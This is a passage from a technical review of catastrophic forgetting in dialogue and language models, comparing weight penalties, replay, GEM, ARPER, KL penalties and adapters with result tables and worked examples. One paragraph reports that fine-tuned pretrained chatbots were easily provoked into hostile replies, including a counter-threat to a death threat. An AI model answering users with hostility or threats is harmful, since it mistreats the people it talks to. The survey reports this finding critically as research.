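|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.82 | 4.28 | 3.84 |
| Equal penalty | 3.18 | 4.60 | 4.18 |
| Mix-review | 3.40 | 4.75 | 4.27 |

The methods rank in the same order on the ratings as on BLEU-2, and both remedies clearly beat plain fine-tuning. He and colleagues report error margins of 0.05 to 0.06, which they label standard deviations but are small enough to be standard errors. If they are standard errors, mix-review's lead over the penalty is unlikely to be due to chance on knowledge (0.22) but could be on engagement (0.09).

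### Using what the user said

They also tested whether the model paid attention to the conversation. They shuffled the words of the preceding text, or deleted 30% of them at random, and measured how much perplexity rose. If a model ignores the context, these changes do not affect its perplexity. Shuffling raised the pretrained model's perplexity on news from 17.33 to 36.56, an increase of 111%.

| Model | DailyDialog: shuffled | Deleted | Switchboard: shuffled | Deleted | Film scripts: shuffled | Deleted |
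|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | +12% | +28% | +4% | +5% | +1% | +3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | +41% | +64% | +17% | +21% | +31% | +23% |
| Equal penalty | +26% | +46% | +19% | +25% | +35% | +26% |
| Mix-review | +60% | +108% | +19% | +30% | +34% | +37% |

He et al. conclude that fine-tuning made the model forget how to use context, and that mix-review largely restored the skill. Mix-review did largely restore it on DailyDialog, but on Switchboard and the film scripts it is at most 14 points ahead of plain fine-tuning. The evidence for forgetting comes from comparing the pretrained model on news with the fine-tuned models on dialogue. The next sentence of a news article probably depends more on what came before than the next line of a phone call, which may be "uh-huh" whatever the other person said. Some of the drop from 111% may therefore come from the change of test text.

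The pretrained models were also easier to provoke into hostile replies. When a user wrote "you're the problem", a mix-review model answered "i hate you", and it replied to a death threat with another threat. Earlier work by He and James Glass had found it fairly hard to draw malicious replies from dialogue models trained from scratch. He and colleagues think the pretrained models are easier to manipulate because they are sensitive to what the user says. The evidence is a handful of examples, each the worst of ten replies, and the researchers didn't measure how often any of the models gave hostile replies.

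### Close in weights, far apart in behaviour

He and colleagues also compared the models as wholes, using the probabilities each model assigned over 10,000 words of news and dialogue. They plotted these with UMAP, a program that places points with thousands of coordinates on a flat map and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. The models with plain fine-tuning sat far from the pretrained ones, while the mix-review models stayed near them. On a second map, drawn from the models' weights, the fine-tuned models lay very close to their starting points, so fine-tuning had changed the outputs a great deal while moving the weights only a little.

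A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network computes a score by multiplying 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1, by their weights and adding the results. If every weight rises by 0.001, the distance between the old and new weights is √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1, but the score rises by 10. If the score is the log-odds of one word over another, the odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If each weight instead moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the distance is still 0.1, but the score typically shifts by about 0.1 and the odds by about 10%.

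The equal penalty is the same in both cases. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, which is negligible for a 22,000-fold change. EWC wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, since all 10,000 weights are equally important here and it ignores how they act together. Training resembles the first case more than the second, because gradients push many weights in directions that add up. Any method that penalises how far weights move has this weakness to some degree. A stronger penalty can compensate, but as usual the model then learns the new domain less well.

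The maps are weak evidence on their own. UMAP distorts distances, and a fine-tuned model may look close to its starting point only because the other pretraining checkpoints on the map are far away. Half of the comparison text was dialogue, where fine-tuning is supposed to change the outputs. The researchers tested only the equal penalty, not EWC.

Later direct measurements support the main finding. Luo and colleagues, whose artificial-grammar experiments separated fast from slow forgetting, tracked how far the weights moved from their pretrained values during fine-tuning. A small movement was enough to suppress the old behaviour, so their penalty on distance couldn't prevent it. The number of steps before the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number before the internal representations disappeared was inversely proportional to its square. A tenfold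 lower rate therefore delays the first loss tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made the representations disappear sooner.

In *Fora*, Zhou and Xie (2026) ran the EWC test that He and colleagues had left out, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. In one experiment they tuned the model for English-Chinese translation and then trained it on COGS, a task that requires turning sentences into logical formulas. In another they tuned it on school maths problems and then trained it on translation.

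| Method | Translation perplexity after learning COGS (4.35 before) | COGS accuracy | Maths accuracy after learning translation (49.7% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.74 | 99.0% | 47.4% |
| Equal penalty | 4.75 | 98.5% | 47.1% |
| EWC | 4.77 | 98.8% | 47.3% |
| Matching the old model's outputs | 4.39 | 92.1% | 48.3% |
| Fora | 4.39 | 98.7% | 48.8% |

Neither weight penalty did better than plain fine-tuning. Their scores on the new task were also nearly the same as with plain fine-tuning, as would happen if the penalties were too weak to matter, so the experiment doesn't show that EWC fails at every strength. Matching the old model's outputs on the new task's inputs preserved translation but made COGS harder to learn.

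In Fora, Zhou and Xie run sample inputs for the old skill through the model, without needing the correct answers, and find the 16 directions in which each layer's input varies most. They then multiply the main weight update by I − QQᵀ, where Q holds those directions, so that the update maps any input lying entirely along them to zero. Changes in other directions are not limited in size. The losses Fora was meant to prevent were small, about two points in maths, and all the results come from one model.

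There is also evidence for tracking how far a model moves from its starting weights. *ORBIT* (2026) uses this distance as a warning of forgetting that takes little compute and no data. It draws on an experiment that fine-tuned Google's Gemma 1B on Amazon product reviews, which suggested that moving far from the starting weights can cause severe forgetting. The method limits the distance by averaging the model with earlier weights. This is compatible with He and colleagues' result, since a large distance can signal forgetting even if a small one doesn't rule it out. But averaging isn't dependable. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, blended three fine-tuned models with their original versions, and in two cases even a small share of the old weights made performance worse.

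### Penalising changes in the output

If outputs are what matter, a penalty can act on them directly. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, train on the new data while comparing the model with a frozen copy of its old self on text from the source domain. For each next word w, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree:

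KL = Σ_w p_old(w) · log( p_old(w) / p_new(w) )

Mix-review uses the same kind of text but trains the model in the ordinary way, to predict each next word. Suppose the old model gives "film" a probability of 0.6 and "game" 0.4. Ordinary training on a text where the next word is "game" pushes that word's probability towards 1, and the balance is restored only on average over many texts. The KL penalty pulls both probabilities towards their old values at once. When Marek and colleagues pretrained a model on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text and fine-tuned it on maths, the model forgot least with the KL penalty and only slightly more with ordinary replay.

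The difference was larger for a chat model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's small chat model, was fine-tuned to write code in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Meta hasn't published the model's pretraining data, so text from another model's training set was used as a substitute. Ordinary training on this substitute caused more forgetting than using no remedy, possibly because the substitute was itself a new domain. Applying the KL penalty to the same text removed almost all the forgetting. The penalty worked equally well on text the model generated itself when given only the marker that opens a document. Someone adapting a downloaded chatbot could therefore do something like mix-review without any pretraining data.

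Marek and colleagues also tested a model with 6 million weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish. It had no spare capacity, so improving its Spanish made its English worse, even with the penalty.

### Knowledge and context in later chat models

Developers began mixing pretraining text into the training of assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI combined reinforcement learning from human ratings with ordinary training on pretraining data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the formula, which adds λ · log p(x), averaged over pretraining text x, to the objective that training maximises. This is mix-review's news term with a constant weight. The added term didn't prevent all losses. When OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-weight model for longer, its scores on two reading tests, DROP and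 SQuAD v2, started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them.

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training but wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Tuning base models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge. Larger models lost less, and the tuned models improved in maths. He and colleagues found similar kinds of losses after conversational training, but theirs were larger, at a third to a half. One likely reason is that the instruction data was broader than DailyDialog. Models that Harmon and colleagues tested after narrow training on code also forgot much more.

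The amount of training also matters. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models on short factual questions. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples and was up to 14 points lower at 1,920. The drop coincided with a sharp rise in the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs. The researchers then reset the weights that had changed most to their pretrained values. Undoing up to 90% of the updates did not lower accuracy, and in some cases raised it by more than ten points. Moving selected weights back toward their old values can thus restore knowledge.

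The closest later evidence comes from Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*. They hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked eight open models to find it. Most of the chat versions did worse than the pretrained versions they came from. When the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that label which words come from the user and which from the assistant, performance recovered and sometimes exceeded the original. The models had learned to pay less attention to text labelled as the user's. The skill was hidden in these models, and changing the format could bring it back. By contrast, switching He and colleagues' film-script model from conversational to news-style prompts left its score at 0.207, so its knowledge may have been more thoroughly lost, although six prompt templates are too few to be sure.

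## Hotels, trains and taxis learned in turn: combining stored examples with weight penalties

A booking assistant that learns to book hotels must still be able to book trains. Two studies, from 2019 and 2020, tested whether storing a few examples from earlier domains prevents forgetting that a weight penalty alone does not. Both used MultiWOZ, a collection of 8,438 English dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains, taxis and tourist attractions. In a single dialogue, a user might reserve a restaurant, ask about a nearby attraction and then book a taxi.

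### Adding a fifth domain to a state tracker

Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, built TRADE, a model that tracks the dialogue state. A recurrent network encodes the recent conversation. For each of 30 pairs of domain and slot, such as hotel and price or taxi and destination, the model then predicts whether the user has given a value. If so, it generates the value from its vocabulary or copies it from the conversation. Copying lets it produce a hotel name that never appeared in training, so new vocabulary is less of an obstacle than it was for the film and Ubuntu chatbot. TRADE needs no domain label because it checks all 30 pairs at every turn.

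The researchers trained TRADE on four domains with all their data. Then they fine-tuned it on 1% of the data from a fifth, around 20 to 30 dialogues, and repeated this with each domain as the new one. They compared plain fine-tuning, EWC, and gradient episodic memory (GEM), which kept 1% of the source data. They tuned EWC's penalty strength on validation data for each new domain.

### How gradient episodic memory blocks harmful steps

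Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, designed GEM at Facebook and tested it on image recognition. They expected a model that simply trained on a small set of stored examples to overfit to them, so GEM uses the examples as a constraint. If Mₖ is the set of stored examples from earlier domain k, and θ_old the weights before training on the new domain, the aim is to

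minimise L_new(θ) subject to L(θ; Mₖ) ≤ L(θ_old; Mₖ) for every earlier domain k

The loss on the old examples may fall during the new training, but it may not rise. GEM enforces this one step at a time. It computes the gradient g of the new loss and the gradient gₖ of the loss on each set of stored examples. If the inner product g · gₖ is zero or positive, a small step that lowers the new loss won't raise the old one. If it is negative, the step would do damage, and GEM replaces g with the closest vector that satisfies all the constraints. With a single earlier domain, that vector is

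g̃ = g − (g · g_old / g_old · g_old) g_old

In the two-weight model, the source loss was 5a² + 0.05b² and fine-tuning started at (0, 0). The source gradient is zero there, so nothing blocks the first step, and a step size of 0.1 takes both weights to 0.1. The second step goes as follows:

1. The new gradient is g = (−0.9, −0.9).
2. The old gradient is g_old = (1, 0.01).
3. Their inner product is −0.9 − 0.009 = −0.909, so the step would raise the source loss.
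4. The corrected gradient is g̃ = (−0.9, −0.9) + 0.909 × (1, 0.01) ≈ (0.009, −0.891).

Weight a stays at about 0.10 and b moves to 0.19. If training continues this way, the weights settle near a = 0.06 and b = 0.86, with a source loss of about 0.05 and a target loss of about 0.45. Joint training reached a source loss of 0.08 and a target loss of 0.42.

GEM also solves the case where EWC failed, in which the source loss was 5(a − b)² and both weights could move together without increasing it. EWC stopped at (0.09, 0.09) because it penalises each weight separately. GEM recomputes the old gradient at the current weights, and that gradient stays at zero as long as a and b are equal, so GEM reaches (1, 1). EWC's penalty approximates the source loss around the old weights and gets less accurate as the weights move away, whereas stored examples give a direct, if noisy, measurement of the source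 loss at any weights.

This method must compute an extra gradient for every earlier domain at every step, and solve a small optimisation problem whenever a step violates a constraint. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) replaces the separate constraints with a single one on the average loss over all stored examples, estimated from a random batch. The one-line formula above is therefore enough, but the loss on one old domain can rise if the losses on the others fall.

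### What the tracker kept

The table gives joint goal accuracy in percent.

| New domain | Old domains: before | Plain | EWC | GEM | New domain: from scratch | Plain | EWC | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 58.98 | 36.08 | 40.82 | 53.54 | 19.53 | 19.13 | 19.35 | 19.73 |
| Train | 55.26 | 23.25 | 28.02 | 50.69 | 44.24 | 59.83 | 58.10 | 54.31 |
| Attraction | 55.02 | 40.05 | 45.37 | 50.51 | 35.88 | 29.39 | 32.28 | 34.73 |
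| Restaurant | 54.69 | 32.85 | 34.45 | 45.91 | 32.72 | 42.42 | 40.93 | 39.24 |
| Taxi | 49.87 | 46.10 | 46.88 | 46.43 | 60.38 | 63.81 | 63.61 | 63.16 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered scores on the old domains by 19 points on average. EWC recovered 18% of that loss and GEM 72%. On the new domains, the three methods' average scores were within a point of each other, though GEM lost 5.5 points on trains. Poor tuning was a likely reason for EWC's weak result on film and Ubuntu dialogue, but it is less likely here because Wu and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength each time.

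The hotel row shows how much a tracker can lose for a small gain. A tracker trained only on the other four domains scored 13.7% on hotels. Training it on about 30 hotel dialogues raised this to 19.1% but lowered its score on the other domains by 23 points. A model trained on all the hotel data scores 55.5%, so the tracker still had much to learn about hotels. Slots such as parking and internet exist only for hotels, so knowledge of trains doesn't help with them.

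By contrast, all four taxi slots take the same kinds of values as slots in the train domain, and TRADE scored 60.6% on taxis without any taxi training. Fine-tuning on taxis therefore caused little forgetting for either method to prevent.

Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that TRADE adapts "without forgetting already trained domains", but the old domains lost 3 to 9 points even with GEM. The comparison also lacks ordinary replay, which would add the stored dialogues to the new training data. Without it, we can't tell how much of GEM's advantage comes from the constraint and how much from having the old dialogues.

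### ARPER: choosing what to store

*Continual Learning for Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Mi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested ordinary replay and combined it with a weight penalty. The model turns a dialogue act, which is an intent with a set of slot values such as "inform, name = La Margherita, food = Italian", into a sentence for the assistant to say. The main model, a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, learned six domains one after another: attraction, hotel, restaurant, booking, taxi and train.

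Their method is called ARPER, short for adaptively regularized prioritized exemplar replay. After the model finishes a domain, ARPER ranks that domain's training sentences by a priority score, lowest first:

U = (loss on the sentence) × (number of slots)^β

The model is confident about sentences with a low loss, which Mi and colleagues take as a sign that they represent the domain well. However, sentences with many common slots also tend to have a low loss, and a memory full of them could lead to overfitting. The factor with β penalizes such sentences. The best value of β was 0.5, which doubles the loss of a sentence with four slots.

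The diversity rule then skips any sentence whose set of slots is already covered. Suppose there is room for three of these four sentences, whose losses are invented for illustration:

| Slots in the sentence | Loss | Priority score | Stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| name | 0.32 | 0.32 | No, same slots as the one above |
| name, area, fee, type | 0.20 | 0.40 | Yes |
| name, area | 0.30 | 0.42 | Yes |

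If places are left after one pass through the list, ARPER clears its record of the kinds of sentence already chosen and goes through the list again, so a second sentence with only a name can still be added.

The total budget is fixed at 250 or 500 stored sentences, however many domains the model has learned. Each domain gets a share in proportion to its training data. With a budget of 250, a first domain with 9,000 training sentences starts with the whole budget. When a second domain with 13,500 sentences arrives, the first keeps its best 100 and the second gets 150. Because the stored sentences are in order of priority, shrinking a domain's share only means cutting the end of its list.

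### The penalty in ARPER

The stored sentences join the training data for the next domain, and an EWC penalty holds the weights near their values after the previous one, much as in Hasler and colleagues' translation models. ARPER computes the Fisher information from the stored sentences alone, so the developer can delete everything else. The strength λ depends on the vocabulary:

λ = λ_base × √(V_old / V_new)

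V_old is the number of words in all the earlier domains together, and V_new is the number in the new one. With 250 stored sentences, the best λ_base was 300,000. If the earlier domains use 1,800 words and the new one 800, V_old/V_new is 2.25, its square root is 1.5, and λ is 450,000. The penalty is strongest when the new domain has few words compared with the earlier ones.

λ_base is probably so large because of how ARPER selects sentences. It deliberately picks those that the model predicts confidently, which cause the vanishing importances that Lee complained about. A large λ can make up for their small scale, but it can't correct the importances if the confident sentences depend on different weights from the difficult ones.

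### Results on six domains

After each new domain, the researchers tested the model on all the domains learned so far and separately on the first one, then averaged the scores over the six stages. They repeated this for six different orders, with each domain first once. BLEU-4 works like BLEU-2 but also counts matching sequences of three and four words. The slot error rate here counts both wrongly added and omitted slots, so it can exceed 100%.

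| Method | Slot errors, all domains (250 stored) | Slot errors, first domain (250) | BLEU-4, all domains (250) | Slot errors, all domains (500 stored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, nothing stored | 64.46% | 107.27% | 36.1 | 64.46% |
| Replay, sentences closest to the average dialogue act | 16.89% | 9.89% | 53.5 | 12.25% |
| Replay, random sentences | 10.93% | 6.96% | 55.2 | 8.36% |
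| Replay, prioritised sentences | 9.67% | 5.28% | 57.8 | 7.48% |
| Prioritised, with equal penalty | 14.94% | 5.31% | 57.9 | 10.51% |
| Prioritised, matching the old model's outputs | 8.65% | 6.87% | 58.6 | 7.37% |
| Prioritised, with dropout | 7.15% | 5.53% | 58.8 | 6.09% |
| ARPER | 5.22% | 2.99% | 59.0 | 5.12% |
| Joint training | 4.26% | 3.60% | 59.9 | 4.26% |

Dropout, which switches off random connections during training, came closest to ARPER. Mi and colleagues found that ARPER made significantly fewer slot errors than its nearest rivals, but the better methods had nearly the same BLEU scores. A sentence that omits the entrance fee can still score well on BLEU because it can share most of its words with the reference.

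In one example, the models had to recommend Downing College, give its address and say that entry is free. The model trained with prioritised replay and dropout omitted the fee, repeated "located at" and inserted a slot for a hotel's area. ARPER included the name, address and free entry.

The equal penalty raised overall slot errors from 9.67% to 14.94%, while errors on the first domain hardly changed. The two-weight model would predict this for a penalty that also restricts changes to the weights the new domains need.

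ARPER's advantage held for two other generators. One was GPT-2, a pretrained transformer with 117 million weights, which forgot less even without ARPER. Its slot error rate was 28.7% with plain fine-tuning, 5.3% with ARPER and 4.8% with joint training.

### Separating the examples from the penalty

Joint training's slot error rate is 60.2 points lower than plain fine-tuning's. Replaying 250 random sentences closes 53.5 points of that gap, choosing the sentences by priority closes another 1.3, and adding the adaptive penalty closes another 4.5. The stored examples therefore account for most of the improvement, but the penalty removes almost half of the errors left after prioritised replay. It also makes the method less dependent on memory size. Doubling the number of stored sentences cut the error rate by 2.2 points for prioritised replay but by only 0.1 for ARPER, which adds the penalty.

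This accounting depends on the order in which the parts go in. Mi and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the full method, in runs that started with the attraction domain:

| Version | Slot errors, all domains | Slot errors, first domain |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARPER | 4.82% | 3.88% |
| Random instead of prioritised sentences | 5.53% | 5.85% |
| Fixed instead of adaptive penalty strength | 5.57% | 4.57% |
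| No replay of the stored sentences | 6.41% | 5.85% |

Without replay, the error rate rises by only 1.6 points. The penalty alone performs about as well as replay alone, which seems to contradict the weak EWC results of Wu and colleagues and of Asghar and colleagues. But the penalty's Fisher information still came from the stored sentences, so these runs do not test EWC without stored data. Mi and colleagues also add stored sentences to the validation set used to decide when to stop training, and may have done so here too. A memory of 250 sentences can therefore help even if the model never trains on them again.

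### The dispute over keeping old data

Researchers usually justify continual learning by pointing out that the old data may no longer be available. Wu and colleagues make the same argument but let GEM keep 1% of the data, which raises the question of why a developer who may keep some of it could not keep all of it.

One reason to use ARPER instead of joint training is that it trains faster. In Mi and colleagues' runs, a pass through the training data for the sixth domain took 17.5 seconds with plain fine-tuning, 39.5 with ARPER and 242.5 with joint training. The stored sentences were less than 1% of the earlier data, so they take up little space.

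Permission to keep the data is a harder problem, because a contract that requires a company to return its client's logs, or a user's request for deletion, applies even if the company keeps only 250 sentences. EWC in its ordinary form has an advantage here because it needs the source data only until training on that domain ends.

How serious this is depends on what the memory contains. ARPER's recurrent generator trains on the assistant's sentences, with names and prices replaced by placeholders, so a stored template contains no information about any customer, but a state tracker such as TRADE has to store what users said.

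Generated sentences are one possible substitute. Mi and colleagues threw away their 500 stored sentences, kept the dialogue acts, and had the trained model write new sentences from them:

| Slot errors, all domains | Real sentences | Generated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, random choice | 9.82% | 9.26% |
| Replay, prioritised | 7.84% | 8.87% |
| ARPER | 4.43% | 5.07% |

ARPER lost only 0.6 points when it kept no text. The developer still has to keep the dialogue acts, and calculating the priority score used to choose them required the real sentences. However, an act is only a list of slots and values, and someone who knows the domain could write 500 by hand. Open conversation has no such lists, but Marek and colleagues' chat model could generate useful replay text from only a start-of-document marker.

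Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Seq2seq Language Generation*, tried to avoid old data altogether. They worked on Amazon's Alexa and objected that ARPER's need for stored data may not scale. Their method has two parts. One is a weight penalty whose importances come from gradients on the new domain's data. The other is a correction for domain shift, the change in how the network represents the same input after further training:

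1. Run the new domain's sentences through both the old and the new model and record how far each encoder output has moved.
2. Group the old outputs into three clusters and compute a weighted average movement for each.
3. When an input from an old domain arrives, find the nearest cluster and subtract its average movement from the encoder output before generating the reply.

If outputs near a cluster have moved by (0.3, −0.1) on average, an old-domain input now encoded as (0.9, 0.2) is corrected to (0.6, 0.3), which should be closer to what the old model would have produced. The method assumes that old inputs have moved in the same way as nearby new ones. It also needs a domain label at test time to identify which inputs to correct.

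With ARPER's set-up and the same recurrent generator, the slot error rates over all domains were:

| Method | Nothing stored | 250 stored sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 64.46% | |
| ARPER | 66.87% | 5.97% |
| Penalty and shift correction | 48.79% | 4.38% |

Without stored sentences, Li and colleagues beat plain fine-tuning by 16 points, but their model still made one error for every two slots, which is useless for a booking assistant. Adding 250 sentences cut the errors to about a tenth. Li and colleagues describe ARPER without stored sentences as equivalent to EWC. But ARPER computes its Fisher information from those sentences, so without them it probably had no parameter importances to use, which would explain why it did no better than plain fine-tuning. The dialogue comparison doesn't include ordinary EWC, which computes importances before the data are deleted.

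Li and colleagues had more success with paraphrasing. They trained BART, a pretrained transformer, on question pairs from Quora, then on Twitter, then on Wikipedia-style text. Plain fine-tuning reduced the Quora score on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, from 60.8 to 42.0, while their full method kept it at 58.0. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which reached 57.2 without the correction. The correction alone reached only 43.4, and Li and colleagues concede that it doesn't play a big role. So far, the evidence that dialogue models can do without old data comes more from work on generated sentences than from shift correction.

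### Which examples to replay, and when

ARPER mixes its stored sentences into every pass through the new data, whereas two methods from 2026 replay stored examples selectively. Both newer methods draw on the psychology of human forgetting, and neither is specific to dialogue. They use large language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged.

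*MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives every stored example a memory strength between 0 and 1. The strength decays with time, and faster if the model's loss on the example is high. Replaying the example resets its strength to 1 and slows later decay. The chance of replaying an example is proportional to its strength raised to a negative power, so with a power of −1, an example at 0.3 is three times as likely to be replayed as one at 0.9. The intervals between replays also get longer as training goes on.

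They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, school maths and competition maths in turn, and averaged the scores on both maths tests and MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 48.5 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 49.2 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| Replay when accuracy drops | 49.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| Schedule only | 49.6 | 53.2 | 54.3 |
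| Choice of examples only | 49.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 |
| Both | 50.8 | 54.4 | 54.5 |

The gains over fixed replay are 1.4 to 1.7 points, and training takes about 5% longer. There was little forgetting to prevent in this short sequence. With eleven tasks, the differences were larger on some early tasks. Qwen's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, was 38.5% without replay, 43.2% with fixed replay and 56.9% with the full method.

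Lu and colleagues favour the examples a model is forgetting, while ARPER stores those it has learned best. A system could use both rules, because they apply at different stages. ARPER's rule selects 250 sentences to represent a whole domain, so badly learned or unusual sentences would be poor choices. Lu and colleagues' rule chooses among examples already in the buffer, where training on a well-remembered one wastes time.

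*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) schedules the replay of stored examples by how far the weights have moved, since the same number of training steps can change a model a lot or a little. The total movement over the first 24 steps counts as one "day", and replay happens after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days, and so on. At each replay, a uniform penalty also pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task. The memory holds 2% of each task's data, or 20 examples.

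One experiment compared several schedules with the same amount of replay on a sequence of 15 text-generation tasks, using Qwen3-0.6B. The score is the average over all tasks after the last task, and backward transfer is the average change on earlier tasks.

| Replay after how many "days" | Average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 42.3 | −2.6 |
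| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Replaying often at first and then less often works best, which makes sense if the weights change most at the start of a new task. The schedule in the first row is modelled on human memory, but simple doubling does just as well, so the analogy isn't needed to explain the result.

Feng and colleagues also averaged the scores over several task orders. Plain fine-tuning scored 8.2, simple mixed replay 34.6 and the full method 42.1, against 48.2 for joint training, so simple replay accounted for most of the full method's gain over fine-tuning. EWC, which stores no examples, reached 32.9, close to mixed replay. But on two sequences of mostly classification tasks, EWC trailed mixed replay by 15 and 20 points.

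Removing the penalty from the full method lowered its score from 42.5 to 39.9. Replacing the equal penalty with one weighted by importance, as in EWC, gave 42.7, so the weighting made almost no difference. In ARPER's experiments, the same choice made the difference between 5% and 15% slot errors. The results may differ because Feng and colleagues apply their penalty only during replay and only to the small LoRA matrices, which leaves the model free to learn the new task outside replay.

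## Thirty-seven domains learned in sequence: penalties, stored examples and adapters compared

ARPER's reply generator learned six domains in turn, but an assistant such as Alexa or Siri needs dozens. Although a programmer can add a domain to a rule-based assistant by writing new rules, *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) points out that an end-to-end neural model needs expensive retraining on all its domains. To test alternatives to retraining, Madotto and colleagues built a benchmark in which GPT-2 learns 37 dialogue domains one after another. They ran it in five random orders and did not give the model the conversation's domain at test time.

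### Four collections of conversations

| Collection | Domains | Training examples | Some of the domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskMaster 2019 | 6 | 64,000 | Pizza, coffee, car repairs |
| TaskMaster 2020 | 7 | 190,000 | Flights, hotels, sport |
| MultiWOZ | 5 | 22,000 | Taxis, trains, attractions |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue | 19 | 72,000 | Banks, alarms, weather |

An example is one input paired with the output the model should produce. The largest domain, TaskMaster's flights, has 36,778 examples, and the smallest, travel in Schema-Guided Dialogue, has 420. After the last domain, the researchers test the model on all 37 and average the scores with equal weight, so Schema-Guided Dialogue makes up half of the final score although it has only a fifth of the data.

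The researchers kept only conversations that stay within one domain. They didn't merge domains that share a name, so the benchmark has four restaurant domains, one from each collection, each with its own slots. This models an assistant that can use several booking services for the same purpose.

The model can learn each part of the job separately or all of it together:

| Setting | Input | Output |
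|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | The conversation | The intent, such as "find hotel" |
| State tracking | The conversation | The intent with its slot values, such as "find hotel (area = north, price = cheap)" |
| Reply generation | A dialogue act, such as "offer (name = Park Lodge)" | A sentence for the user |
| End to end | The conversation, and later whatever the booking system returned | The intent and slot values, and then the reply |

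### Seven training methods

Plain fine-tuning, the equal penalty and EWC store no examples and add no weights to the network. For both penalties, the researchers tried strengths from 0.0001 to 100. Replay mixes 50 stored examples from each earlier domain into the new training data, so the memory holds 1,850 examples by the end.

A-GEM uses the same 50 examples per domain to block harmful training steps. Madotto and colleagues chose it over the original GEM, which they found impractical for a model with as many weights as GPT-2.

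LAMOL, which Fan-Keng Sun, Cheng-Hao Ho and Hung-yi Lee introduced in 2019, stores no examples. The model learns both to do the task and to write training examples like the ones it has seen. Before training on a new domain, it writes examples of the earlier domains, then trains on them together with the new data.

The seventh method, AdapterCL, is Madotto and colleagues' own. It freezes GPT-2 and trains a separate adapter, a small block of weights, for each domain. The reference is joint training on all 37 domains.

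### How an adapter works

An adapter sits on top of each of GPT-2's transformer layers and changes that layer's output H:

Adapter(H) = ReLU(LN(H) W_E) W_D + H

H has one row of d numbers for each word, and d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2. Layer normalisation (LN) rescales each row to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned scale and shift. The matrix W_E compresses the row to b numbers, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W_D expands the result back to d numbers. Because H is added at the end, the adapter only has to learn a correction to it.

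Suppose d is 2, b is 1 and a word's row is (1, 2). Normalising the row gives (−1, 1). If the weights in W_E are 0.2 and 0.6, the compressed value is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. If the weights in W_D are 0.5 and −1, the correction is (0.2, −0.4), and the layer's output becomes (1.2, 1.6). If W_D were zero, the output would be the same as GPT-2's.

The bottleneck size b limits how much an adapter can learn, and the researchers tried 10, 50, 100 and 200. At 100, one domain's adapter has about 1.9 million weights across all 12 layers, or 1.5% of GPT-2's 124 million. The 37 adapters together have 69 million, more than half as many as GPT-2. The total grows in proportion to the number of domains, because adapters lack the sideways connections that make progressive networks grow quadratically.

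Training a new adapter changes neither GPT-2 nor the older adapters, so each domain keeps its score if the system picks the right adapter.

### Choosing an adapter without a domain label

The system runs the input through every adapter and uses the one that gives the lowest perplexity. This works because the training loss covers the input as well as the output, so the hotel adapter also learns how people ask for hotels. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-wrapped Continual Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, use the same rule and illustrate it with a user's request for a restaurant in San Francisco. The loss on that request is 0.12 with the adapter for TaskMaster 2019 restaurants, 1.8 with the one for coffee and 2.1 with the one for MultiWOZ trains.

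In Madotto and colleagues' tests, the rule picked the right adapter for 95.4% of inputs in the end-to-end setting, 98.0% in intent recognition, 98.2% in state tracking and 94.0% in reply generation, where the input is only a dialogue act. A trained classifier could also choose the adapter, but it would need updating for every new domain and so would be prone to forgetting.

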